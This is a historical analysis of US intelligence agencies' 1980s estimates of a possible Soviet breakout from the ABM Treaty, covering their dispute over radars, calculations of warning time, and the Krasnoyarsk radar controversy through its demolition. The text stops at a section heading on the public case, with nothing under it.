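The agencies made only general judgments about a full attack. They thought a defense with 1,400 to 3,500 launchers would substantially reduce the effect of US missiles if the systems worked reasonably well. It would weaken a retaliatory strike more than a first strike, because fewer warheads would arrive, and at a slower rate. But the defenders would have to use many of their interceptors to protect the large radars. The United States might need hundreds of warheads to be confident of destroying all of those radars directly, though it could open selected corridors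 with far fewer.

Without a detailed analysis of effectiveness, the completion dates cannot show when the defense would become militarily significant. The agencies acknowledged their uncertainty but thought the consequences of a Soviet missile defense were serious enough to make "even a low probability" a cause for concern.

The four deployments also excluded anti-aircraft missiles. Fifteen years after the main Tallinn dispute, the DIA's director thought that the SA-5 might be able to stop some warheads if it had handover data, freeing the dedicated interceptors for harder targets. He thought the newer SA-10 might have a limited role too. The other agencies judged both missiles unsuitable unless the Soviet Union upgraded them and tested them openly.

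The agencies were less sure about the SA-X-12, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union was developing for its ground forces. They assumed certain design features and concluded that the system could have a significant ability to defend small areas against long-range missiles. The intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and Navy thought the evidence was too thin for this conclusion and that, on less generous assumptions, the capability would be marginal. If the more alarming judgments about anti-aircraft missiles were right, counting only the launchers in the four deployments would understate Soviet defenses.

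### How likely the agencies thought a breakout was

The CIA's 1982 estimate put the chance that the Soviet Union would abrogate the ABM Treaty and deploy missile defenses beyond its limits in the 1980s at 10 to 30 percent, which it described as "fairly low" but still significant. All the agencies thought abrogation unlikely in the next two years or so.

This is the probability that the Soviet Union would begin to exceed the treaty's limits. The chance that it would complete a nationwide defense by 1990 had to be lower, because Soviet leaders might abrogate the treaty late in the decade or build more slowly than in the fastest schedules. The estimated probability also covers only a Soviet decision to break the treaty. If the United States withdrew first, the agencies thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly deploy a defense of about 2,000 launchers, perhaps after expanding the one at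 Moscow.

The main argument against abrogation was that the treaty benefited the Soviet Union. It had restrained American defenses while Soviet offensive forces grew, and it seemed to have slowed US research. Moscow had a missile defense, while no American city did. A breakout might provoke the United States and its allies into a long military buildup that would undo Soviet gains of the 1970s and 1980s. The agencies also mentioned the cost and the weak leadership they expected as Leonid Brezhnev's rule ended.

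The Army's intelligence chief put the chance of abrogation below 10 percent. He argued that the limits on American warheads under the SALT arms agreements let Soviet planners work out how large an attack a defense would have to face, and that they would lose that information if the treaties collapsed. But he thought deployment would be more likely in the 1990s, because the Soviet Union had invested heavily in air defenses and shelters that would remain incomplete without a missile defense.

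The head of the State Department's INR also considered abrogation unlikely, though he gave no percentage. He thought Soviet leaders still feared that American technology and industry could outpace theirs, as they had when they accepted the treaty, and would also worry about political damage in Western Europe.

The table partly supports his view that the Soviet Union could not have a significant defense in the 1980s. The nationwide defense is not complete before 1990 in Force A or Force B. The Soviet Union could finish 2,000 launchers in the 1980s only in Force C, which the Air Force considered implausible. However, the western defense might be ready by 1989 in Force B, so the INR view also depended on a judgment that partial defenses would not be significant.

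The DIA's director thought the main text might have understated the likelihood of deployment, but he offered no higher number because he believed the available intelligence could not support one. In his view, the Soviet Union had accepted the treaty partly to keep American missiles undefended while it built the forces to destroy them. By 1982 it had those forces and better missile-defense technology, while the United States was planning missiles that would be harder to destroy. The treaty might therefore have served its purpose for the Soviets. He also expected a Soviet propaganda campaign to weaken the Western response.

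Much of his evidence was about capability. He cited the tests, the improving radar network and what he saw as an adequate and growing production base, and concluded that the Soviet Union had taken "essentially all the steps necessary to prepare for a decision to deploy". These preparations would make a breakout faster, but a government might also make many of them if it only wanted the option of a defense in case the United States left the treaty. They are therefore stronger evidence that the Soviet Union could deploy a defense than that it intended to.

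Earlier projections also gave some reason for caution. Colonel Wood's 1969 analysis for the Pentagon projected a maximum Soviet force for 1976 that included about 650 reliable long-range interceptors. The Soviet Union stopped at 64 launchers, fewer than the treaty allowed, so the treaty explains only part of the difference.

The 10 to 30 percent figure reached a wider set of military planners in February 1983 through the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* (1983), a broader estimate of Soviet nuclear forces that also included the Army, INR and DIA dissents. The agencies had carried these judgments over from the October estimate, so the second document does not independently support them.

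## The agencies' dispute over whether existing radars were enough

The agencies drew up separate schedules for Forces A and B partly because they disagreed about whether a nationwide defense needed new radars in the interior. The answer also determined how much warning the US could still get from radar construction.

In the CIA's 1982 estimate, the agencies disagreed about whether the border radars were suitable. Their technical ability to track targets was not in dispute. The disagreement was mostly about their locations and how easily an attacker could disable them. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence and the head of INR thought the radars were unsuitable. The director of the DIA and the Army's intelligence chief thought they were suitable, even the older Hen House models. The other participants endorsed neither view.

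### The case for new interior radars

The CIA and INR believed that the United States could "quickly and easily" overcome a defense that relied on the border radars. These radars stood at the edge of the country with limited defenses, so ballistic missiles, aircraft and cruise missiles could all reach them. Aircraft and cruise missiles would have to cross far more defended territory to attack a radar deep in the interior. The CIA and INR claimed only that an interior radar would be less exposed.

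The border radars also faced outward, so they could not detect a warhead coming from behind. A missile launched from a submarine south of the Soviet Union, for example, might hit a north-facing radar from the rear. The CIA and INR thought this weakness would remain however many interceptors the Soviet Union placed around the radar, presumably because the interceptors would have no long-range tracking data on the warhead.

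The same geometry left gaps in battle management. After a warhead passes over an outward-facing radar, the defense can only predict its path unless another radar can see it. Some approaches had no large-radar coverage.

Their last objection was that nuclear explosions could black out the radars. A nuclear explosion at high altitude knocks electrons loose from the surrounding air, and these absorb and bend radar signals. Doubling a radar's frequency cuts the absorption, measured in decibels, to about a quarter, but the border radars operated at low frequencies. According to the CIA and INR, warheads exploding beyond the reach of any defending interceptor could make one of these radars useless for minutes or even hours. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a well-timed blackout of a few minutes could hide much of an attack. Bell Laboratories faced the same problem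 in the 1960s and raised the frequency of the American perimeter radar.

The CIA and INR concluded that a defense extending beyond the western USSR would need four or five new large radars to have a chance against current US missiles. They assumed that these radars would be in the interior, cover every direction and operate at a higher frequency. As of October 1982, US intelligence had not seen any of these prohibited radars under construction.

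### The case that the border radars would do

The DIA and the Army replied that interior radars would have much the same weaknesses. Large radars are fixed buildings, and ballistic missiles can strike them in the interior as well as on the border. Aircraft and cruise missiles could reach radars on the border more easily, but they fly far more slowly than ballistic missiles. The two agencies thought that in the most likely kinds of war, aircraft and cruise missiles would arrive too late to stop the radars from tracking the main missile attack.

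They expected the Soviet Union to place more missile defenses around the border radars during a widespread deployment, and thought this would give the radars some protection against attack from behind. They pointed out that nuclear explosions can black out any radar, but that keeping the whole network blacked out would be a significant military operation in itself. They also thought distance would help, because explosions over the interior would not affect a radar on the border, and explosions from the defense of a border radar would not blind the engagement radars protecting targets in the interior.

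These are good answers to the arguments about location and blackout, though the answer about blackout depends on how well the United States could coordinate an attack. The DIA and the Army had less to say about the gaps in coverage, which would remain even if the border radars survived the entire war, because a radar cannot track a warhead on an approach it does not face.

The agencies disagreed partly about which war the radars would have to survive. A US force that had not yet been attacked could time explosions in front of the radars and then send its main attack through the blackout. All the agencies accepted that this would be harder after a Soviet first strike, because the United States would have fewer weapons and might struggle to coordinate them. They also thought Soviet leaders would value a defense most after such a strike, so the border radars looked better in the scenario that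 mattered most to the case for a breakout.

But the agencies also thought that a Soviet planner would have less confidence in the system because it could lose a radar to only a few warheads. The DIA and the Army had shown that disabling the network would be difficult, but not that Soviet leaders would rely on it to defend the country.

The Army and the DIA agreed about the radars but disagreed about the chance of abrogation, so an agency's position on the radars did not determine how likely it thought a breakout was. The radar question was about how quickly the Soviet Union could act if it chose to.

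### Whether the Flat Twin could work alone

The large radars mattered less if the Flat Twin could work without their handover data, but it would then lose time searching for targets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engagement radar's beam covers one square degree of sky and stays on each patch for a hundredth of a second. Searching a sector 60 degrees wide and 20 degrees high means checking 1,200 patches, which takes 12 seconds. A warhead moving at 7 kilometers per second covers 84 kilometers in that time. If a distant radar has already narrowed the target's position to an area three degrees on each side, the engagement radar needs to check only nine patches. That takes less than a tenth of a second, during which the warhead moves about 600 meters. The engagement radar can use the time saved to track other warheads and guide interceptors.

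The CIA thought a site or region would need many Flat Twins, partly because warheads might arrive together from different directions. The DIA and the Army had more confidence in a single radar. They argued that many regions would not need radar coverage of the whole sky, and they thought one Flat Twin could cover more than the corridor through which US intercontinental missiles would approach. Where the Soviet Union wanted wider coverage, it could assign adjoining sectors to several radars.

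If a Flat Twin could search a useful sector alone, a few of them facing inland could help defend a border radar from behind and cover some of the approaches that the large radars missed. If the CIA was right about the Flat Twin, neither use would help much without a great many radars. The CIA, the DIA and the Army each held a view of the Flat Twin that supported their view of the large radars, so an error about the Flat Twin would have weakened an agency's position on both.

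It also complicates the CIA's view of warning. If enough Flat Twins could make a site self-sufficient, the Soviet Union could in principle have done without the interior radars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defense has 100 sites and Soviet factories make 50 Flat Twins a year. Production takes two years with one at each site and eight years with four. The second plan is slow and expensive, but most of the extra work happens inside factories. A Soviet government that cared more about secrecy than speed might have preferred it to building four or five very large radars that satellites could photograph, although the CIA evidently doubted that a defense without those radars would work well.

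### The compromise in the estimate

In the main text, the agencies predicted what Soviet leaders would do after deciding to exceed the treaty limits, without settling which side was right about vulnerability. The agencies thought the leaders would want defenses in place as fast as possible, so the leaders would use every large radar they had, including those on the border. They would add some defenses around the border radars and gradually improve them. They would also build the interior network, though finishing it by the early 1990s would depend on how urgent the work was and whether the components were available.

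The DIA and the Army dissented from the last part. They conceded that the Soviet Union might build extra radars as backups, perhaps many simpler ones, but they saw no evidence of such a plan and did not think the defense would need them.

The main text's prediction is plausible even if the CIA was right that the border radars were fragile, because a government in a hurry may accept fragile radars for a few years rather than have none.

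Radar construction was harder to rely on as a warning in the western USSR. The agencies thought that the two large radars at Moscow, Dog House and Cat House, could support sites across much of the region, but that a viable defense would probably need more radar support. Some of that support could come from the border radars and some from a new search radar, possibly at Moscow. The unfinished radar near Pushkino might also serve this purpose, but the agencies could not tell whether it could search at long range. The treaty allowed missile-defense radars around Moscow, so the Soviet Union might have been able to complete the radar network for a western defense without building anything in a prohibited place.

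### How much warning each view left

Under the CIA and INR view, building an interior radar would give warning because it would delay completion of a nationwide defense and could reveal the program before the extra launchers appeared.

Suppose that Soviet leaders made their decision in 1982, as the agencies assumed, and that crews started the interior radars in 1983. Suppose also that US analysts recognized them a year later. Under Force A, a 2,000-launcher defense would be ready in 1993, so the building time is 10 years from the first visible work. With the six-year response time used earlier, the margin is:

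*10 − 1 − 6 = 3 years*

If the DIA and Army view is right, the breakout becomes visible only with the extra launchers in 1985, so the margin is the −1 to 1 year already calculated for Force B.

The two views therefore differ by two to four years of warning in this example. One to three years come from the later completion date, and one comes from earlier recognition. This difference could determine whether a country that needs six years to respond is ready before the defense works.

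The United States could easily lose the extra year of notice. Its analysts needed more than two years to work out what the Pushkino radar was for. With a similar delay, they would not recognize the interior radars until 1985, when the launchers would be appearing anyway. The margin would fall to two years, and all of the remaining advantage would come from Force A's later completion date. An interior radar would be more suspicious than one at Moscow, but the Soviet Union could still claim that it was for tracking objects in space.

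If the DIA and the Army were right, most of the warning that radar construction could provide had already passed by 1982. Some of the new border radars were still unfinished, and the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985) estimated that the whole network would be complete at the end of the decade. But because these radars were permitted, finishing them would not show that a breakout had begun. The warning would have to come from launch sites, the production of engagement radars and interceptors, or new missile defenses around the border radars. Both the main text and the DIA and Army dissent led analysts to expect these defenses as one sign of a breakout, and satellites had a reasonable chance of seeing them.

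The compromise in the main text falls between these cases. The margin depends on how much of the country a defense must cover to matter militarily. If only a nationwide defense with its own interior radars counts, the first calculation is the better estimate. If a defense of Moscow and the western USSR is enough, it could be ready before the interior radars are, and the United States would have less time.

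The disagreement also affected what the agencies could conclude from the absence of interior radars in satellite imagery. For the CIA and INR, it was good evidence that an effective nationwide defense was still years away, but it was almost no evidence of this for the DIA and the Army, because they would not expect the Soviet Union to build those radars even if it was about to break out.

### What evidence could have settled it

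Finding one large radar in the interior would not have settled the dispute. The CIA and INR could have treated it as the start of the network they thought a defense needed. The DIA and the Army had already said that the Soviet Union might build extra radars as backups, so they could have accepted it without changing their view of the border radars. A group of interior radars, built at the same time and covering every direction, would have been harder to explain as backups.

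Tests of the Flat Twin could have been more useful. If US sensors had recorded it finding and engaging several warheads at the Sary Shagan range without outside data, the CIA's position would have become hard to defend. Repeated tests in which another radar always gave it the target's position would have supported the CIA's position, but less strongly, because engineers may provide such data just to make a test easier.

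According to GlobalSecurity, Soviet designers planned to supply the Flat Twin system with data from early-warning radars. This supports the DIA and the Army on one point, because the designers did intend to use radars on the border. It also suggests that they thought the Flat Twin needed the extra data. But they were planning for a very small attack, so the plan does not show whether Soviet commanders would have trusted the same radars in a large nuclear war.

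Blackout was harder to test because the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty had ended American and Soviet nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Analysts could learn a radar's frequency from its signals, but they had to calculate the effect of many explosions on the radar using data from a few older tests. The agencies had not done a detailed simulation of a US attack on the whole network for the estimate. Such a simulation would have helped to show how many warheads the attack required and how precisely they had to arrive.

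The most direct evidence would have come from the Soviets themselves. Plans for sending tracks from the border radars to interceptor sites, or exercises in which crews practiced doing so, would have shown that commanders intended to rely on the radars. An internal Soviet study of how long the radars would survive would have been even better. The agencies wrote of Soviet leaders, "We do not know how they assess these capabilities," referring to the performance of Soviet missile-defense systems in general.

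In 1982 the agencies thought they were unlikely to resolve many of their technical disagreements within several years, and they had trouble assigning probabilities to the competing interpretations. As they expected, they still disagreed in 1985 about whether the Soviet Union would rely on the large radars to support a widespread defense. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) recorded the same disagreement, along with continuing differences over whether the radars were suitable for battle management at all.

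## The Krasnoyarsk radar as a test of warning time

In July 1983, nine months after the agencies finished their estimate, a US satellite photographed a large, prohibited radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. Soviet crews had probably started work there in the first half of 1981, so construction was already under way while the agencies were debating whether a nationwide defense would need such radars.

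US officials came to regard the Krasnoyarsk radar as the clearest Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty. The radar also tested the idea that radar construction would give warning of a breakout, because the United States had to find it, decide what it was for and choose a response before it was finished.

### How long the radar went unnoticed

The first photographs of the Krasnoyarsk radar showed it half-built, though cloud hid the receiver building. Crews had finished the frame of the transmitter building and installed antenna modules to about three-quarters of its height, according to *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analyzed satellite photographs for the US government.

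The analysts estimated when construction began by comparing the site with two similar radars they had followed from an earlier stage. The transmitter at Pechora, in northern Russia, had taken about two and a half years to reach the same point, and the one at Sary Shagan about two years. The analysts concluded that crews had probably been working at Abalakovo for two to two and a half years.

The true delay could be a few months shorter, because the analysts used their latest satellite photographs, taken after July 1983, for the comparison. It could also be longer, because the receiver building seemed to be 6 to 12 months behind the pace of the earlier radars, assuming that crews had started both buildings together. If the whole project was running slowly, work must have begun earlier than the comparison suggests.

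Press accounts varied more. The Wall Street Journal's August 1983 editorial *Soviet ABM Breakout* put the construction at two years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (March 1985) put it at "several years" and reported that US analysts thought planning must have begun at least five years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) dated the start to about 1979, a decade earlier, which would make the delay about four years.

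These accounts are mostly consistent if they count from different events. Soviet designers and officials had to plan the radar and choose a site before construction began, and a satellite could not have seen this planning. The 1979 date may refer to the decision to build or to early work on the site, or it may be approximate. Two to two and a half years is the best estimate of the detection delay because it is the only one known to be based on photographs.

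The United States probably took so long to find the radar because its satellites were not photographing the Abalakovo area often or closely enough. Analysts had found the new interceptor silos around Moscow within months of the start of work, but there they knew where to look. In March 1985 the Los Angeles Times blamed the delay on cloud and the long Arctic night, but these can hardly be the whole explanation. Abalakovo, at about 58 degrees north, has short winter days but no polar night, and two summers passed before the discovery.

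### The space-tracking explanation

The treaty required early-warning radars to be on the border and face outward. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, instructions for US negotiators that President Reagan approved in August 1988, described how far the Krasnoyarsk radar was from meeting those requirements. It was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across Soviet territory toward a border 4,600 kilometers away. The treaty prohibited both early-warning and battle-management radars at that location, but the Soviet Union claimed the treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars.

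The two sides first argued about the radar in 1983, in the Standing Consultative Commission. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described the exchange from a leaked secret report. General Richard Ellis, the US commissioner, asked the Soviet Union to stop work until they had settled the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge groundless. He said the radar would follow manned Soviet spacecraft and help verify agreements on the use of space. Ellis replied that it was in the wrong place to observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing.

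The 1988 instructions added that the radar might track some satellites in medium and high orbits, but only infrequently, and that other Soviet radars were better suited to the work. The antennas' tilt also counted against the Soviet explanation. The National Photographic Interpretation Center noted that the older Hen House radars used for satellites had antennas tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, which together covered the sky. Both antennas at Krasnoyarsk were tilted at 20 degrees, a good angle for watching the horizon.

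### Early warning or battle management

Rejecting the Soviet explanation established that the radar was illegal, but not what it was for. The photographic analysts thought it was for early warning. Its receiver was apparently going to be 86 meters high and 95 meters long, the same size as those at Pechora, Sary Shagan and a third site, Lyaki, and its transmitter matched the one at Sary Shagan. All of these radars were tilted at 20 degrees, while the two battle-management radars at Moscow were tilted at 25 and the unfinished radar near Pushkino at 30. The new radar also faced a gap in Soviet early-warning coverage to the northeast, the last one remaining according to the report that Gertz obtained.

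The tilt is weak evidence by itself, since the early-warning radars and the ones at Moscow differed by only five degrees. The 1988 negotiating instructions stated that physical features could not reliably distinguish a missile-defense radar from an early-warning radar. The resemblance to known early-warning radars also did little to answer the DIA and the Army, which thought that such radars could manage a battle too.

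Twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, argued in a 1988 letter to Reagan that the radar was probably for battle management. National security adviser Colin Powell passed the letter on with his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The senators wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each of the 12 Safeguard radars the United States had planned in 1969, and that it was near important missile fields. By building it so far inland, the Soviet Union had given up at least six minutes of warning, a serious loss when a missile's flight lasts about half an hour. The senators thought this pointed to a purpose other than early warning.

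High power does not show which of the two purposes the radar served, because an early-warning radar also needs it to detect small warheads thousands of kilometers away. The lost minutes are a better argument, but cost could explain them. To cover the same sector legally, the Soviet Union would have needed one or two radars in northeastern Siberia, far from the main transport routes. An administration arms control specialist told the Los Angeles Times in 1985 that the Soviets could have built on the periphery "at somewhat higher cost", though he took this as a sign of how little they cared about the treaty. Even with six minutes less warning than it might have given, the radar was a large improvement on having none in that sector.

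Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that the Pentagon and the CIA emphasized different things about the radar. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, argued that such radars "constitute the foundation" of any territorial defense. At a Senate hearing in June 1985, Lawrence Gershwin of the CIA agreed that Krasnoyarsk could send tracking data to the radars that guided interceptors, but cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide defense.

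Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, went further in a written answer to Senator William Proxmire after the hearing. He raised two of the objections from the 1982 estimate, that these radars were vulnerable to direct attack and potentially to nuclear blackout, and said analysts disagreed about how suitable they were for battle management. He thought it would always be questionable whether a defense that depended on a few such sites was worth having. He also said the CIA remained concerned about the Soviet potential to deploy such a defense.

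Perle was talking about what a defense needs before it can work, and Gates was talking about whether it would survive an attack. Both could be right, because the slowest part of a defense to build may also be the easiest to destroy. But neither argument is evidence of what Krasnoyarsk was for, because both apply equally to the legal radars on the border.

The radar's frequency was more informative. It was reportedly about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of that of modern battle-management radars. A radar operating at ten times the frequency would suffer only about a hundredth as much absorption, in decibels, from a nuclear explosion. A designer who expected the radar to direct interceptors through a series of nuclear explosions would have had good reason to choose a higher frequency.

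The Soviet Union might still have wanted the radar for both purposes. In *Krasnoyarsk radar*, an April 1985 article in The Christian Science Monitor, the physicist Michael Lewis suggested that the radar was a hedge against the new American Trident D-5 missile. He calculated that a full Trident force, together with existing Minuteman missiles, might destroy over 95 percent of Soviet land-based missiles. A large radar was the only part of a defense for those missiles that the Soviet Union would have to start many years in advance. Even if the Soviet Union never built the interceptors, the radar might give it enough warning to launch its missiles before US warheads arrived.

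Lewis's theory accounts for the design, the location and the nearby missile fields, but he was guessing at Soviet motives. An internal Soviet note dated 24 December 1986, which George Washington University has published in English translation, favors a simpler explanation. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into the country, and that it faced that way to cover the northeastern direction of missile attack. He also noted that the Americans were disputing the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space. He had little reason to disguise the radar's purpose in an internal note, though the note is too short to rule out a secondary role.

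After the ABM Treaty ended, Russia built a new early-warning radar in the same part of Siberia, at Yeniseysk, near Abalakovo. It began combat duty in 2017. All of this makes it very likely that the Krasnoyarsk radar was mainly for early warning and that the Soviet Union put it in a prohibited place to save money. Like the other radars of its type, it could still have helped a missile defense somewhat.

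### What the visitors found in 1987

In early 1984 the photographic analysts thought the outside of the radar could be complete by 1986. The secret report described by Gertz forecast that the radar would be operational by 1988, and press reports gave 1987. The analysts' forecast seems to have been about right. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1987 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, described a French satellite photograph from late 1986 in which both buildings appeared to have their outer covering.

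The inside of the radar was much less advanced. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two outside scientists visit the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that they spent four hours there, saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, and took about 1,000 photographs. They judged that the radar was shoddily built and at least two years from completion. They saw no reinforced walls or other protection against a nuclear blast, and concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to be usable in a missile defense.

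If they were right, the radar could not have operated before September 1989, one to two years later than the forecasts and more than eight years after crews probably broke ground. The forecasts assumed that work would continue at a normal pace, but the Soviet Union had slowed it down, so the difference does not show that the forecasts were careless. The perimeter radar in North Dakota had also needed more than two and a half years of equipment work and testing after its building was ready. Satellite images can show when a radar has its roof and outer panels but not how much electronics is inside.

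The visit also left some doubt about how far construction had ever progressed. The September 1987 commentary described an empty shell with no antennas or equipment for sending or receiving signals. Yet in 1983 the photographic analysts had seen crews stacking antenna modules on the transmitter. Photographs from the visit showed cables that appeared to have been cut, screw holes that showed signs of use, and corrugated metal over the receiver that would have blocked radar signals. The analysts may have misjudged what the modules contained, or crews may have removed equipment before the visitors arrived. If crews did remove it, they might have been able to reinstall it in less than two years.

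Some of the visitors' conclusions were weaker than their observations. They said the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time" because it was not operating and therefore not deployed. The commentary rejected this, pointing out that the treaty counted installations under construction. A rule that applied only to working radars would also have given up the years of warning that the limits on radars were supposed to provide. The State Department said the radar was still a violation and warned against drawing conclusions from a single visit when the Soviet Union wanted good publicity.

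In response to the point about shoddy work, the Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* argued that a radar has to stand above ground whatever the risk, and that Soviet military equipment was often crude but effective. That is a fair reply to complaints about workmanship, but a weaker one to the lack of blast protection. A radar meant to manage a nuclear battle should at least be able to survive an explosion some distance away, but the visitors found that this one had ordinary windows on most floors and depended on outside electricity.

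### The material-breach debate of 1988

In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the United States had to decide whether that was enough. The ABM Treaty was due for its five-year review by October 1988, and officials disagreed about whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which in international law means a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Such a declaration would have let the United States suspend some or all of the treaty in response.

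According to the White House paper that Powell sent Reagan for a meeting on 6 July 1988, every agency agreed that the ban on such radars was essential, because building one takes years and so gives warning that a country is moving toward a nationwide defense. Most agencies thought Krasnoyarsk was a material breach because the work already done had eroded that warning.

Others thought the grounds were insufficient at that point. The United States had known about the radar for four years and had already called it a serious violation and demanded its removal. The Soviet Union said it had stopped work, which some evidence supported, and had hinted that it might take the radar down as part of a new strategic arms treaty. These are mostly reasons against escalating the dispute, and they do not show that the warning was intact.

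If crews started the radar in 1981 and would normally have finished it in 1988, it had a lead time of about seven years. The visitors who saw it in 1987 thought at least two years of work remained, so by this rough calculation, up to five years of warning from this radar had been lost.

Krasnoyarsk probably had a much smaller effect on warning of a nationwide defense. It was a single low-frequency radar facing one way, far short of the interior network that the CIA and INR thought such a defense would need. If the DIA and the Army were right that the border radars were enough, most of the warning was already gone and Krasnoyarsk took away little more. Finishing Krasnoyarsk would have reduced warning most if a defense could rely on the border network but still needed the northeastern gap filled.

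According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed declaring a material breach of the ABM Treaty. They argued that the United States had no project it wanted to start outside the treaty, while the Soviet Union could build a nationwide defense fairly quickly if the treaty collapsed. The Pentagon, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the CIA favored a declaration. They thought crews could quickly equip the radar buildings while they stood, and that the Soviet Union should not benefit from breaking the rules.

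The White House paper gave further arguments on both sides. Supporters of declaring a breach thought that if the administration would not act on such a clear violation, later administrations would find it even harder to act on ambiguous cases. Opponents replied that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak and might lead Congress to pass laws keeping the United States within the treaty.

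Reagan compromised by making Krasnoyarsk the main subject of the review and telling the Pentagon to study possible responses, but putting off any declaration. His negotiators were to demand that the Soviet Union demolish both buildings and blow up their foundations. They were to refuse an offer to remove only the equipment, and to say that even a complete freeze on construction would not be enough. These terms followed from the concern about warning time, since the Soviet Union could restart from an intact shell with much of the slow work already done.

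The Soviet delegation would not agree, and the review broke up on 31 August 1988. The United States announced that it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and this remained its main response. The *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President’s Assistant*, written late that year, forwarded the Pentagon's study of other responses. These included 50 more Minuteman III missiles, better devices for getting warheads through a defense, delayed retirement of old missile submarines and a limited American missile defense.

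More than five years after the radar was found, Frank Carlucci thought that every option on the list had drawbacks and limited military value, and that Congress was unlikely to pay for them. He called the refusal to conclude new treaties "a most fitting political response". He also warned that none of the options would counter an actual Soviet nationwide defense, and that countering one would probably take an effort ten times as large.

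### The Soviet admission and the demolition

Soviet leaders had been considering a bargain since at least November 1987. In George Washington University's translated memorandum *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov, proposed trading Krasnoyarsk for limits on US radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which they also called violations. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

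The United States refused to trade radars it considered legal for one it considered illegal. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in September 1988 Shevardnadze raised another proposal, to turn the site into a center for space research. A year later he told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar completely and without conditions.

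On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also said that building the radar there had been a mistake and that the country's leaders had taken some time to learn the whole truth. He implied that the military had misled them. This may well be true of the first years of the dispute, before Gorbachev and Shevardnadze took office. But almost three years before the speech, Katayev had written that the radar contradicted the treaty, and 11 months after Katayev's note, Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum proposing a trade. Soviet leaders probably kept the radar for a while because they hoped to get something in exchange.

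In October 1990 the Moscow newspaper *Rabochaya Tribuna* ran an article on the radar's "sad fate" under the headline "Hitting a Secret Installation With a Sledgehammer". The following January it printed readers' letters in reply, which the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) translated as *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991).

### How much warning the United States had

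US officials agreed that the radar was illegal much sooner than they agreed on what it could do. The administration called it "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985, 19 months after its discovery. The photographic analysts had taken only about six months to conclude that it was for early warning. But according to the Pentagon's study in late 1988, the agencies still disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would rely on radars of this type to manage a widespread defense.

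Suppose the radar had been the first step in a real breakout that followed the slowest of the 1982 schedules, in which a 2,000-launcher defense would be ready about 10 years after work on the interior radars began. If the United States needed six years to field an answer and started as soon as it saw the radar, the margin would be:

*10 − 2 to 2.5 − 6 = 1.5 to 2 years*

If the United States waited to respond until February 1985, when it firmly concluded that the radar was illegal, the delay would be about four years and the margin would be roughly zero. If it waited for the agencies to agree about battle management, the Soviet defense would be ready before the US response. The earlier example gave a margin of three years because it assumed that analysts would recognize an interior radar within a year.

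This calculation probably makes the danger look greater than it was. In a real breakout, the Soviet Union would also have been building other interior radars and, later, hundreds of launchers, so analysts would have had more evidence than one ambiguous site. The agencies took a long time to agree about Krasnoyarsk partly because the other signs of a breakout never appeared. The United States could also have begun work on countermeasures before it was certain.

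Lewis argued in 1985 that the treaty had worked, because its terms exposed a violation long before it could matter militarily. He was right about this radar, which the United States found four to five years before the earliest dates anyone expected it to operate, and which never did operate. In March 1985 the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Kenneth Adelman, told the Los Angeles Times that Soviet violations had not yet harmed US security, and the Pentagon had not asked for money to offset them.

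The United States used the time to negotiate, which was reasonable if the radar was for early warning, so it never had to test how quickly it could field a military response. Six years passed between the radar's discovery and the Soviet promise to dismantle it. Negotiation succeeded under a Soviet government that wanted better relations with the United States and was willing to admit past violations. US planners in 1983 could not have counted on dealing with such a government.

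## What officials told the public from 1983 to 1989, and what later estimates said

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program to find out whether new technology could protect the United States from ballistic missiles. US agencies had until then argued about a Soviet breakout mostly in secret, but officials now began to warn of it in public, partly to argue for SDI. The agencies revised their secret estimates throughout the decade, and the declassified versions show how far the public claims matched what the government believed.

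### The public case

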